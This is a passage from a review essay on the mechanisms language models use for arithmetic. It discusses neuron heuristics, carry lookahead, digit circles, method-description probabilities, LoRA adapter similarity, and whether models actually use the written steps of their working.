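In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in the MLPs, mainly in Llama3-8B, using problems with all four basic operations. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last token, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. These components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it got right. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the answers.

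Many of these neurons each follow a simple rule. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 140 to 165, so that only 158 gets all three increases. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a "bag of heuristics", and argue that it is neither a general algorithm nor a memorised list of answers.

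An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Accuracy fell much further when they disabled neurons from several of the rules that apply to a problem. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 of these neurons per layer was enough to bring it close to zero.

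So the neurons matter for the problems their rules describe, though the account explains the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail where too few rules apply, but the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons raised the correct answer's score only slightly less on the failed problems. The researchers also found the categories of rules by looking at the neurons' responses, and they note that people tend to impose their own concepts on a model. Their models take each number as a single token, and they say that a model that takes each digit separately might work differently.

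### Looking one digit ahead

The lookahead rule that Baeumel and colleagues propose uses carries, but only approximate ones. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the model correctly gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 as the first digit. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the model has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

The rule predicts more errors when there are more numbers to add, because the ones column of four numbers can produce a carry of up to 3. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. With random digits, 30% of sums of four numbers are ambiguous, compared with 10% for two numbers, and guessing in those cases would get 85% of first digits right overall. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 88% because they treat every possible column sum as equally likely. The accuracy of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B fell roughly as the rule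 predicts, and somewhat further than predicted for sums of eight or more numbers.

Llama-3 writes up to three digits at once, so the researchers tested it on six-digit numbers. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the first half of the answer depends on a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, where the digits add up to 9. Llama-3's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in such sums, but it was much higher when the hundreds digits produced the carry by themselves.

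The noisy carry estimate from *The Shape of Addition* could produce a similar pattern. Two sums with the same answer could separate the proposals:

- In 341 + 261 = 602, the tens digits add up to 10, so a model that looks one digit ahead has no need to guess.
- In 347 + 255 = 602, they add up to 9, so that model should be wrong half the time.

The numbers formed by the last two digits add up to 102 in both sums, so a model with a noisy estimate should fail equally often on each. A model that adds by columns but sometimes loses a carry should do somewhat worse on the second, where the carry from the ones digits causes another carry from the tens. Baeumel and colleagues' test of direct carries included tens digits adding up to more than 9, so it could have hidden a weakness that appears only when the tens digits add up to exactly 10.

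### Where the predictions agree

The table shows what each method predicts for a model that must answer without writing out its working. Digit circles have no row because they describe only how a model stores numbers.

| Method | Probe for the carry | Probe for the result's digits | Errors on long carry chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column addition | Succeeds | Each digit becomes readable once its incoming carry is known | More likely as the chain gets longer |
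| Rough size and last digit | Succeeds if the operands' digits are readable | Last digit and rough size first, exact higher digits later | Depend on the estimate, so they also occur without carries |
| Rotation | Succeeds if the operands' digits are readable | Readable once the circles for the sum have formed | Often off by 10, with or without a carry |
| Many partial rules | Succeeds if the operands' digits are readable | Readable once enough rules have contributed | No specific prediction |
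| Looking one digit ahead | At least 95% accurate on random sums | The next digit is readable, later ones much less so | Half wrong if the next column adds up to 9, however long the chain |

A carry probe is almost useless for choosing between these methods. Yan's probes reached nearly 100% accuracy in LLaMA-3, and every method in the table is consistent with that result. Even a model that uses only one digit of lookahead is consistent with it if the hidden state contains the ones digits, because the probe can use those digits even though the model doesn't.

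Probes for the result's digits are more informative, but the layer at which they start to succeed is hard to interpret. Nikankin and colleagues could read the whole answer from Llama3-8B's last token only from layer 16 on. A model would produce this result whether it combined partial rules, rotated circles in the middle layers or worked out carries. The low scores for the ones digit in Mistral and Gemma support a short lookahead but don't rule out that a carry from the ones column propagates.

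The methods differ much more in their errors and in what an intervention should do. GPT-J's errors of 10 are evidence against lost carries in that model, but they provide little evidence about Qwen3-4B, whose errors do depend on the digits to the right. GPT-J reads and writes these numbers as single tokens, while Qwen3-4B writes one digit at a time. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that a model such as Gemma-2-9B, which splits numbers into digits, needs additional steps to combine them.

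Tokenization can't explain all the disagreement. At least some of the evidence for each of partial rules, digit circles and a short lookahead comes from Llama-3-8B, and part of the evidence for rotation comes from the closely related Llama3.1-8B. Unless one of the studies is badly wrong, a single model can show all of these patterns, so some of them are probably the same computation described at different levels of detail.

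### Can partial rules make up a procedure?

One rule for numbers ending in 6 and 9 covers very few sums, but a hundred such rules, one for each pair of digits, give the last digit of every sum. A pupil who adds by columns relies on the same memorised table. Column addition is a procedure because each result feeds into the next step, and a list of neurons with their rules doesn't show whether a model is organised this way.

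More recent work suggests that some of the neurons are organised into separate groups. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than adding on a circle of 12 months. Across all their tasks, it reused the same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Each group of these neurons computes the sum on a circle of a different size.

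Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* works through 6 + 8 on three of these circles. The sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. Together these remainders show only that the answer ends in 4. The third is enough to show this, so the first two serve only as a check. The model needs larger circles to tell 14 from 4 or 24. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) also lists circles of 20, 50 and 100, and treats the mechanism as several interacting parts, which can be overlooked when it has a single name.

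This makes the neuron and rotation accounts similar. A neuron that responds to sums in a certain range, or to sums ending in a certain digit, may be a small part of a calculation on one circle. The companion paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes the rough-size and last-digit paths in Haiku as essentially low- and high-precision versions of the Clock. But some important features respond to numbers that start with particular digits, such as 95, and can't be described by any combination of the proposed circles.

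None of these findings includes a separate carry. The clearest cases of specialised parts for carrying come from small transformers trained only on arithmetic. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyses a one-layer network that splits addition into parallel streams, one for each digit, and uses different algorithms for different positions. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) fully verifies an addition network. When the researchers put that network inside a larger one and trained it to subtract as well, the larger network reused much of the addition circuitry.

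Satariyan and colleagues say this research has identified parts of a network that handle carrying and borrowing. It shows that transformers can learn to carry when their training rewards it.

The most direct way to decide between these explanations is to test them all on the same problems. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this for a different task, comparing two quantities with units. The researchers wrote out several candidate explanations in advance, including the correct rule. They then measured how well each one predicted the model's answers and the effect of swapping parts of the model's hidden state. A combination of heuristics predicted these best, but the researchers add that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

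For addition, the candidates could be the methods in the table, and the test problems could include pairs such as 341 + 261 and 347 + 255. Both parts of a model might contribute, so the swaps would have to show how much each affects the answer.

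## Does the probability of a described method show which method a model favours?

Researchers can also compare several methods on the same problems without looking at hidden states. Balter and colleagues gave two language models a multiplication problem followed by a short description of a method, and measured the probability each model assigned to the description. The description of decomposition was the most probable in both models. But a description can be probable for reasons unrelated to how a model multiplies, and we can check some of those reasons using the study's figures.

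### How the test works

The models were two versions of Qwen3-VL, which accepts text and images, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Each description opens with a different instruction. For column multiplication, it is to start with the ones digits; for decomposition, to split a factor into place-value parts; and for rounding, to use a nearby round number and then compensate. None of the descriptions mentions the operands, so the same words can follow any problem, whether the problem is given as text or as an image. Balter and colleagues wrote several paraphrases of each description and averaged their scores.

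The score is the forced-completion loss, the average negative log probability per token, written ℓ(h) for a description h. The experimenters also scored a neutral opening, "Let me solve this multiplication problem step by step", and reported the difference:

Δℓ(h) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(neutral).

A negative difference means that the model finds the description more natural than the neutral opening. If both texts have the same number of tokens, T, the difference is also a likelihood ratio:

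−T Δℓ(h) = log [p(h | problem) / p(neutral | problem)].

The condition of equal length matters because a longer text can have a lower loss per token and still be less probable as a whole. For example, a 12-token text with a loss of 6.9 per token is about 360,000 times less probable than a 10-token text with a loss of 7.0 per token. The descriptions were short and similar in style but not exactly equal in length, so Balter and colleagues call the difference in loss per token a normalised score of naturalness when the lengths differ.

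Even when the two texts are equally long, the ratio shows only which one the model is more likely to write. A likelihood ratio usually compares how well two hypotheses predict the same observation, such as how well "uses columns" and "uses decomposition" predict a particular wrong answer. Here the model stays the same and the texts differ, so the ratio doesn't compare two hypotheses about the model.

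### Problems that suit one method

Balter and colleagues built a set of 1,000 problems for this test, choosing each so that one method would clearly take the least work. If the operands have n and m digits, of which s and t are not zero, their estimate of the work for column multiplication is n × m digit products plus a small penalty for carrying and adding. For decomposition, it is m × s or n × t digit products, whichever is smaller, plus the additions. For 47 × 60, that is four digit products by columns and two by decomposition. The estimate for rounding depends on how far the operands are from a round number, so 49 × 51 counts as a rounding problem.

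The dataset includes a problem only if the cost of its lowest-cost method is below the next lowest by at least a fixed margin. Its public release, cjerzak's *MultimodalMathBenchmarks*, lists the three costs for every problem and assigns 701 problems to training, 155 to validation and 144 to testing.

The labels identify the method that needs the fewest digit operations, but different operations may be difficult for a language model. If neither operand contains a zero, columns and decomposition also need the same number of digit products, so the label depends only on the smaller penalties and on discounts for certain easy factors.

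### Decomposition comes first, but not by much

The table gives the results for the 144 test problems. The first row is the loss of the neutral opening, and the other rows show how far each description's loss was above or below it.

| | 30B, text | 30B, image | 235B, text | 235B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral opening (loss) | 7.53 | 4.50 | 4.91 | 4.19 |
| Decomposition | −0.51 | +0.92 | +1.47 | +1.46 |
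| Rounding | −0.44 | +1.65 | +1.88 | +2.21 |
| Column multiplication | −0.44 | +0.98 | +2.34 | +2.27 |

Of the descriptions, decomposition has the lowest loss in every column. But the 235B model assigns every description a higher loss than the neutral opening, and so does the 30B model when the problem is an image. For two ten-token texts, a difference of 1.47 in loss per token makes the neutral opening about 2.5 million times more probable than the description of decomposition.

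That doesn't mean the 235B model avoids decomposition. The neutral opening reads like the start of a chatbot's reply and the descriptions read like headings followed by instructions, so a model may give a higher probability to the neutral opening whichever method it then uses. The sign of the difference also depends heavily on the neutral opening. In the 30B model, the loss for the decomposition description was lower with images (5.42) than with text (7.02), but the loss for the neutral opening fell by almost twice as much, which turned a negative difference into a positive one.

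None of the descriptions is close to what the models would write unprompted. A loss of 7.02 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 1,100 per token. The test therefore ranks three very unlikely texts, and the ranking may be a poor guide to the replies the model would give.

### Wording matters more than the problem

In the 30B model, the losses for text problems were 7.02 for decomposition, 7.08 for rounding and 7.09 for columns. The standard errors, 0.01 to 0.02, measure how much each average would vary with a different sample of problems, so they don't show whether these small gaps would persist with different wording.

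Wording has a larger effect. For a single problem, the losses for paraphrases of the same method had an average standard deviation of 0.39, more than six times the gap between decomposition and rounding. The standard errors imply that the losses varied by only about 0.1 to 0.3 between problems. Adding problems can't average out the effect of wording, because the same paraphrases follow every problem. If we treat the paraphrases as a random sample of possible wordings, each method would need nearly 300 of them for a gap of 0.06 to be twice its standard error.

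The 235B model gives stronger evidence. In text, its description of decomposition scored 0.41 higher than the one for rounding and 0.87 higher than the one for columns, while scores varied by about 0.40 across paraphrases. With four paraphrases of each description, for example, the lead over columns would be about 2.5 standard errors and the lead over rounding about 1.4. Chance differences in wording could then explain the lead over rounding, but probably not the lead over columns.

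Even if a model reliably gives one method's description a higher probability than another's, the difference might be due to the wording rather than the method. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different expressions for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a limited amount of probability. A model that often multiplies in columns might call the method "long multiplication", "the standard algorithm" or nothing at all, and each alternative reduces the probability of the wording used in the test.

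They correct for how probable each text is before the model is given the particular question. The neutral opening can't do this, because subtracting the same number from all three losses leaves their order unchanged. In this test, one could measure the loss of each description after a general request to multiply two numbers, then measure how much it falls when the model is given 49 × 51. This correction would remove any preference the model has for one method on all problems, but would show whether its preference depends on the operands.

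A more direct check would be to let the models answer freely and count how often each method appears in their working. This could give a different result from the probabilities. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of tests of whether language models use people's correct pronouns, notes that probabilities measured in a fixed template can conflict with what a model generates, partly because the model might never have written the rest of the template.

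### Does the preference follow the problem?

If the losses reflect a choice of method, the description of rounding should do better on 49 × 51 than on 47 × 60. Balter and colleagues report that, for the 30B model, the description with the lowest loss matched the method a problem was designed for in 34.0% of cases with text and 33.3% with images. For the 235B model, the figures were 28.5% and 30.6%.

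The match rate must compare only the three methods, because the neutral opening, if included, would have won almost every time and left hardly any matches. In the 235B model, it beat decomposition by an average of 1.47 in text, and the descriptions' losses varied little between problems. Chance is therefore about 33%. If it were 25%, as it would be with four options, 34.0% would be a modest success. With 144 problems, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so all four results are consistent with guessing.

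A second measure does include the neutral opening. It converts the four losses into shares that add up to 100%, with each share proportional to e^(−ℓ), then averages the intended method's share over the problems that suit it. In the 30B model with text, these averages were 27.9% for decomposition, 26.5% for rounding and 25.8% for columns.

All three shares are slightly above 25%, but we need to compare them with what they would be if the problem made no difference. We can estimate this by calculating the shares from the average losses over all the test problems. In each cell of the next table, the first number is this estimate and the second is the reported share on problems that suit the method.

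| | Decomposition | Rounding | Column multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, text | 28.7% / 27.9% | 27.0% / 26.5% | 26.9% / 25.8% |
| 30B, image | 20.3% / 22.3% | 9.7% / 10.5% | 19.1% / 17.8% |
| 235B, text | 15.5% / 15.2% | 10.3% / 12.4% | 6.5% / 5.9% |
| 235B, image | 16.1% / 18.7% | 7.6% / 8.8% | 7.1% / 6.8% |

The estimates are approximate because a share calculated from an average loss differs slightly from the average share. A method's share rises by at most 2.6 points on problems suited to it, and column multiplication does slightly worse on the problems designed for it in all four cases. The models may generally favour the description of decomposition, but there is little sign that they choose a method to suit the operands.

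### New wording, wrong steps and traps

In one of three further tests of what the losses measure, Balter and colleagues replaced the descriptions with paraphrases in a different style. The match rate for the 30B model went from 34.0% to 31.2% with text and from 33.3% to 34.0% with images, and for the 235B model it rose by about two points in both formats. They infer that the test doesn't just pick up familiar wording, because if it did, the match rate would have collapsed. But the match rate was already at chance, so it would not have collapsed either way. The rise in variation between paraphrases, from about 0.4 to about 0.7, is a clearer result and confirms that the losses depend strongly on wording. It would be more useful to know whether decomposition kept its lead in the new style.

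Another test compared the loss on a correct step of each method with the loss on an incorrect step in the same form. For 47 × 36, the pair might be "7 × 6 = 42" and "7 × 6 = 43". With text, the correct step had the lower loss in 100% of cases for both models. With images, it did so in 97.9% of cases for the 30B model and 100% for the 235B model. The 30B model's three failures were all on problems suited to rounding.

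Unlike the general descriptions, these steps depend on the problem. The result shows that the models can recognise correct arithmetic in all three methods, so it can't show which method they use. A model that has learned 7 × 6 = 42 will give the correct step a higher probability whether it appears in a column layout, a decomposition, or a method the model has never used.

The size of the preference varies with the method, but it doesn't match the main test's results either. In the 30B model with text, the gap between the incorrect and correct steps was largest for columns (0.55, against 0.12 for decomposition), although columns had the least probable description. In the 235B model, decomposition had the largest gap with text (1.98) but the smallest with images (0.09). The gap is an average over all the tokens in a step, so it may partly depend on how many of them the mistake changes.

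The last test used 30 trap problems, in which a familiar cue is misleading. Some look suitable for rounding but need an awkward correction. On these, the share for rounding rose from 26.5% to 34.5% in the 30B model and from 12.4% to 15.6% in the 235B model. The description doesn't change, so the operands must have caused the rise. This is the best evidence that the scores depend on the problem at all.

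It is harder to say what the response means. The share for columns also rose on the traps aimed at that method, from 25.8% to 31.7% in the 30B model and from 5.9% to 12.1% in the 235B model. But across all the traps, the 30B model's average loss increased for both rounding (from 7.08 to 7.14) and columns (from 7.09 to 7.30). A method's share can rise while its description becomes less probable, if the probability of the competing texts falls further. Each type of trap also has only a few problems. The released data list the kind of error each trap should cause, so one could test whether a model that scores the description of rounding highly then makes rounding errors.

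### Training a model to use one method

Balter and colleagues next tried to push the models towards a single method. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For each weight matrix, the addition is

ΔW = BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so that together they have far fewer entries than the original matrix. Each adapter learned from about 1,000 solutions that a program had written out using one method. A fourth adapter, the style control, learned the general format of such solutions without the arithmetic of any particular method.

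The experimenters tested the three method adapters on all 144 problems, which gave 432 comparisons for each model. In the 30B model, 113 answers changed from right to wrong and 1 changed from wrong to right. In the 235B model, 117 changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right.

The unmodified models answered only 49.3% and 57.6% of the text problems correctly, which left plenty of room for improvement. If these are the right starting points, the adapters made about half of each model's correct answers wrong and corrected hardly any of the wrong ones. An error analysis found that the working left out a partial product in 12 cases for the 30B model and 8 for the 235B model. It found no lost carries, so most of the loss in accuracy remains unexplained.

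The adapters changed which description had the lowest loss in 313 of the 432 comparisons for the 30B model and 291 for the 235B model. But one would expect this after training on 1,000 examples of a particular text, and it doesn't show that either model now multiplies differently inside.

### Do different weight changes mean different methods?

To compare the adapters directly, Balter and colleagues joined all the entries of ΔW into one long vector for each adapter and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair:

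similarity = (ΔW₁ · ΔW₂) / (‖ΔW₁‖ ‖ΔW₂‖).

A similarity of 1 means two adapters change the weights in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are perpendicular. In the 30B model, the similarity was 0.07 between the column and decomposition adapters, and 0.12 between the rounding adapter and each of the others. In the 235B model, all three values were between 0.03 and 0.06. The researchers take these low values as a sign that the models use separate sets of parameters for the different methods.

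Low similarity is normal for vectors this long. Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, calculate that two random vectors with 14 million entries have an average similarity of about 0.0002, ignoring the sign. The method adapters are much more similar than that, so they seem to have learned something in common, perhaps the general format of a worked solution. Watanabe and colleagues caution that low similarity doesn't by itself show that two adapters work independently.

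Adapters with nearly perpendicular weights can even do almost the same thing. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, trained 15 adapters on a related Qwen model to predict brain activity in people watching films. The adapters differed only in their random starting values. Their average weight similarity was 0.026, but the changes they made to the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.934. This happens because A starts with random values and changes little during training, which confines each adapter to its own random set of directions. Ying and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare what adapters do to a model's activations, not their weights.

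To control for random starting values, Balter and colleagues retrained adapters for the same method with different seeds and compared them. In the 30B model, the average similarity was 0.26 between adapters for the same method and 0.11 between adapters for different methods. In the 235B model, it was 0.15 and 0.04. The content of the training therefore affected the adapters.

But the examples for different methods also differed in their wording and type of problem, both of which adapters for the same method shared. The rounding examples used numbers close to a round number, many of the decomposition examples had factors ending in zeros, and many of the column examples needed a lot of carrying.

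Different training data can produce such a gap without any difference in method. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, trained adapters for image classifiers and found an average similarity of 0.424 between separate runs on the same dataset, but only 0.014 between runs on different datasets. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared 150 adapters trained on separate documents and found that even when the documents were closely related, the adapters' weights were almost as near to perpendicular as when the documents were unrelated.

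One could separate the effect of the method from that of the data by training all three adapters on the same problems, then training a second column adapter on a different type of problem. If the method shapes the weights, the two column adapters should be more alike than the column and rounding adapters trained on the same problems. Comparing how the adapters change the hidden states, as Ying and colleagues advise, would be better still. For example, one could test whether the rounding adapter makes 1,800 and 108 easier to decode for 47 × 36.

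### An internal router or general disruption?

Balter and colleagues suggest that the unmodified model has an "internal router" that selects a suitable method for each problem, and that this works better than enforcing any single method. An adapter would then lower accuracy by overriding the router's selection.

The router explanation predicts little damage when an adapter's method suits the problem and much more when it doesn't. For example, forcing a model to round on 49 × 51 shouldn't override a good choice. Exactly one of the three adapters fits each problem, so the method suits the problem in 144 of the 432 comparisons and doesn't in the other 288. Comparing the damage in these two groups would test the explanation. The main experiment gives it little support, since the preferred description matched the intended method no more often than chance.

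The style control doesn't impose any method, yet nearly all the changes it caused were also for the worse. Balter and colleagues accept that the problem is therefore broader than specialising in one method, and suggest that training on artificial solutions disrupts the model's normal routing. But the result doesn't require a router, and points to the simpler possibility that training disrupted the model's ability to calculate or to write out its working carefully.

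Other research makes such general disruption plausible. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) found that models lose less of their other abilities when they are trained on text to which they already assign high probability. Leaving the most improbable tokens out of training helped about as much as using model-written text. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that handle images. Training on worked solutions from GPT-4o, to which the models assigned lower probability than to their own, interfered more with their prior knowledge. The solutions in the adapter experiment came from a program with fixed templates, so the Qwen models may well have assigned them low probability too.

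The training problems may also have been too small. The rounding adapter's training problems contained no operand above 505, whereas the average difficulty score of the test problems corresponds to multiplying two six- or seven-digit numbers. Problem size can't be the whole explanation, because the adapters caused errors on problems that the models had previously got right, and those were probably among the easier ones.

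Training another adapter on the model's own correct solutions to the same problems would help decide between these explanations. If accuracy did not fall, unfamiliar text would be the likely cause of the damage. If it still fell, the cause would more likely be the choice of problems or the training settings. A router would become a serious candidate only if adapters did clearly less harm on the problems that suited their method.

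The experiments also do not compare the preferred description with the intermediate numbers inside the model. The 235B model could favour the description of decomposition while its hidden states for 47 × 36 contain the column totals 42, 49 and 16, or neither these totals nor the numbers that decomposition would produce. Balter and colleagues list this gap among their limitations, where they repeat that the test is not "a direct readout of the model's internal algorithm".

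## Does a model follow the arithmetic steps it writes down?

Balter and colleagues measured the probability a model assigns to a description that someone else wrote. A model's own working looks like better evidence, since the model produced it for the problem at hand. For example, a model using long multiplication to work out 62 × 79 might write 558 for 9 × 62, then 4,340 for 70 × 62, then a total of 4,898. Each number becomes part of the input for the next step, so the model can get the total by adding the two rows. But if it could have produced 4,898 without the rows, they may be correct and still play no part in the answer.

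A model may not follow the arithmetic steps it writes down. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried a 1, but the pathways researchers traced in it worked differently. Bai and colleagues' network still multiplied correctly after training had removed its written steps. The obvious test is to change a number in the written steps, let the model continue, and see whether the later numbers change to match.

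### Altering a partial product

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma2-9B. The models multiplied two-digit numbers, and the prompt fixed the layout as two partial products, their sum, and the final answer.

The experimenters raised or lowered one partial product by a random amount between 1 and 9 and let the model write the total again. They then did the same with the other partial product. If 558 becomes 563, for example, the rows add up to 4,903. They counted the model as following its working if at least one of the two new totals equalled the sum of the rows after the change. They labelled every other outcome as direct recall of the answer.

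They also checked whether the unaltered working was coherent, that is, whether the two partial products added up to the final answer. Wrong partial products pass this check if the model adds them correctly. The table combines the two checks, with results as percentages of the test problems.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, and the total follows a change | 12.2 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
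| Coherent, but the total doesn't follow | 7.9 | 23.6 | 15.8 |
| Not coherent, but the total follows a change | 26.2 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| Neither | 53.7 | 10.2 | 23.8 |
| Correct final answers | 34.7 | 76.3 | 62.9 |
| Agreement score (0 to 1) | 0.587 | 0.590 | 0.759 |

The agreement score is the average of two F1 scores, one for each label:

F1 = 2 × (problems with the label on both checks) / (problems with the label on the first check + problems with the label on the second check).

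For Qwen3-8B, this gives 0.79 for working that is coherent and followed, 0.39 for working that is neither, and an average of 0.59.

Llama has the smallest share of problems with coherent working that it doesn't use, but only because so little of its working is coherent. Among problems where a model's rows add up to its answer, Llama ignores the change in 39%, Qwen in 29% and Gemma in 23%.

Llama's results contain a second sign that its answers don't always come from its rows of partial products. Its final answer was correct in 34.7% of cases, but its rows added up to its answer in only 20.1%. So in at least 14.6% of cases, its answer was correct even though its rows didn't add up to it. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, for instance if Llama wrote 434 instead of 4,340 and let the row's position imply the final zero.

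Hong and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen3-14B. It was more accurate than Qwen3-8B (80.5%) but followed an altered partial product less often, in 45.6% of cases compared with 66.3%. Hong and colleagues don't infer a general trend from one extra model.

### What an ignored change could mean

Recall is one of several ways a model could reach a total that doesn't follow from the altered row. The next table shows the total each would produce for 62 × 79 after 558 is changed to 563.

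| How the model gets the total | Total | Label in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the written rows | 4,903 | Follows the working |
| Remembers that 62 × 79 is 4,898 | 4,898 | Recall |
| Works out 62 × 79 again in its hidden states | 4,898 | Recall |
| Notices that 9 × 62 is not 563 and uses 558 | 4,898 | Recall |
| Adds the written rows but makes a slip | 4,893, for example | Recall |

The design can distinguish exact addition of the written rows from other procedures, but it can't tell recall, recomputation and correction apart, because all three leave the total at 4,898. That total therefore doesn't rule out long multiplication, since the model may silently work out 9 × 62 and 70 × 62 again and add those results instead of the numbers it wrote.

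A model could plausibly correct the altered numbers, because they are easy to recognise as wrong. The factors appear beside each partial product. The row for the tens digit must end in 0, so changing it by 1 to 9 always gives a wrong last digit. Each row also appears twice, once beside its factors and again in the final addition, so if one copy is left unaltered, a model can read the right number there.

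We can use the coherence figures to partly check for addition errors. If Qwen3-8B always added its written rows, its 82.0% rate of coherent working would be its success rate at addition. It should then follow a change in at least 82% of cases, and in up to 97% if its successes in the two altered runs were independent, but it did so in only 66.3%. The same argument applies to Gemma. Unless altered rows are unusually hard to add, both models must sometimes have used something other than the written rows.

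Slips in addition could explain nearly all of Llama's results. If Llama had a 20.1% chance of adding correctly on each of two independent attempts, it would get at least one sum right 36% of the time, which is close to the 38.4% of cases in which it followed a change. Its label may depend mainly on whether it happened to add correctly.

Even when the total follows the change, that is little evidence of how the model produced the leading digits. Changing a row by at most 9 alters the tens digit of the total about half the time and the hundreds digit only about one time in twenty. A model could estimate the leading digits from 62 and 79, take only the last digits from the rows, and still pass most of these tests.

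### A probe for whether the model uses its rows

Hong and colleagues used the labels from the alteration test to train a linear probe. The probe uses the hidden state just before the model writes the total to predict whether the total would follow a change, so applying it requires no alterations. Unusually, it predicts how the model gets the next number rather than an intermediate quantity such as a carry.

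The paper's main text describes the internal labels as the probe's predictions, but according to an appendix, the multiplication figures in the four-way comparison needed no probe. Those figures therefore seem to come directly from the alteration test, unaffected by the probe's errors.

On held-out data, the probes were 83% to 91% accurate across multiplication and two non-arithmetic tasks. They could have done this by detecting whether the model would answer correctly, since models that follow their rows also tend to be more accurate. To test this, Hong and colleagues compared problems where the model followed its rows to a wrong answer with problems where it ignored an alteration but had answered correctly. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's average score for "follows" was 0.585 for the first group and 0.340 for the second, so it detects more than correctness. In Gemma2-9B, the scores were 0.595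 and 0.496, so the probe gives little indication either way for correct answers that don't depend on the rows, which are the cases that matter most.

As a separate check, the experimenters measured the model's attention to the two partial products while it wrote each digit of the total, using the five attention heads that best matched the alteration labels in the training data. This check agreed with the alteration test on 73.0% of problems for Llama, 65.3% for Qwen and 78.4% for Gemma. Labelling every Qwen problem as "follows" would agree on about 66%, so the check adds no support for that model. It does better than always choosing the most common label by 11 points for Llama and 18 points for Gemma.

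Measuring attention can't show why a model ignored a change either. A model that corrects 563 to 558 has to read the altered row first, so it may attend to that row as much as a model that adds 563 does.

### What training on the measure changed

Hong and colleagues then trained the models to make the two labels agree, using the probe to supply the internal one. In the simplest method, they sampled several solutions to each problem, kept those where the labels matched, whether or not the answer was correct, and trained the model on them. Two other methods used a reward:

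reward = score for a correct answer + λ × (1 if the labels agree, otherwise 0), with λ = 1.

The best method for each model raised the agreement score from 0.587 to 0.692 in Llama, from 0.590 to 0.678 in Qwen and from 0.759 to 0.870 in Gemma. Accuracy rose by 8 to 16 percentage points. Rewarding agreement alone also improved accuracy on multiplication, but rewarding correct answers alone left agreement near or below its original level.

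A model could raise its score by using its rows more, or by writing incoherent rows when it doesn't use them. In Qwen3-8B, the largest shift was the 7.6% of problems that moved from coherent rows that the model didn't use to coherent rows that it did. The model could also have made this shift by getting better at addition, because a total counts as following a change only if it is exactly right.

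To test this, the researchers measured how often altering the partial products changed the output at all. Among the problems that had moved towards agreement, this rate rose from 29% to 72%, averaged over the models. The increase supports the idea that the models really changed how they get their totals. But the researchers had selected these problems because their labels improved, which exaggerates the effect. Across the whole test set, the rate also rose, but by less.

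### When the model needs its working

A model can plausibly remember two-digit products but is less likely to remember four-digit ones, which Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) used in a similar experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B to write out every digit product, carry, partial product and running sum. A version trained to answer without writing out these steps had difficulty with three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones.

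They replaced one number in the model's finished working, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In 7,383 of 9,999 cases (74%), the final answer was the one the procedure gives with the new number. For example, when they changed the carry out of the ones column in 8,493 × 7 from 2 to 4, the model answered 59,471 instead of 59,451, correctly adding the extra 2 to the tens digit.

Zhu and colleagues compare the written numbers to variables in a computer program, which store a value that later steps read. The comparison does not hold for about half of the failures. In one example, the model was working out 7,967 × 1,000 and had written a carry of 0, which the experimenters changed to 9. The next digit changed accordingly, but the model still wrote the original partial product. It had apparently copied 7,967 and appended zeros instead of collecting the digits it had just written.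 The experimenters found 1,291 such shortcuts, mostly in multiplication by 0 or 1. Most of the other failures were mistakes in adding the partial products or in assembling them from their digits.

The 74% isn't directly comparable with the figures from Hong and colleagues, because Zhu and colleagues trained their model on this exact layout and some of their replacements changed the final result, which the model only had to copy. But the experiment makes it unlikely that the failures came from recalling the whole product, and the shortcuts show that a model can use one written step and bypass the next.

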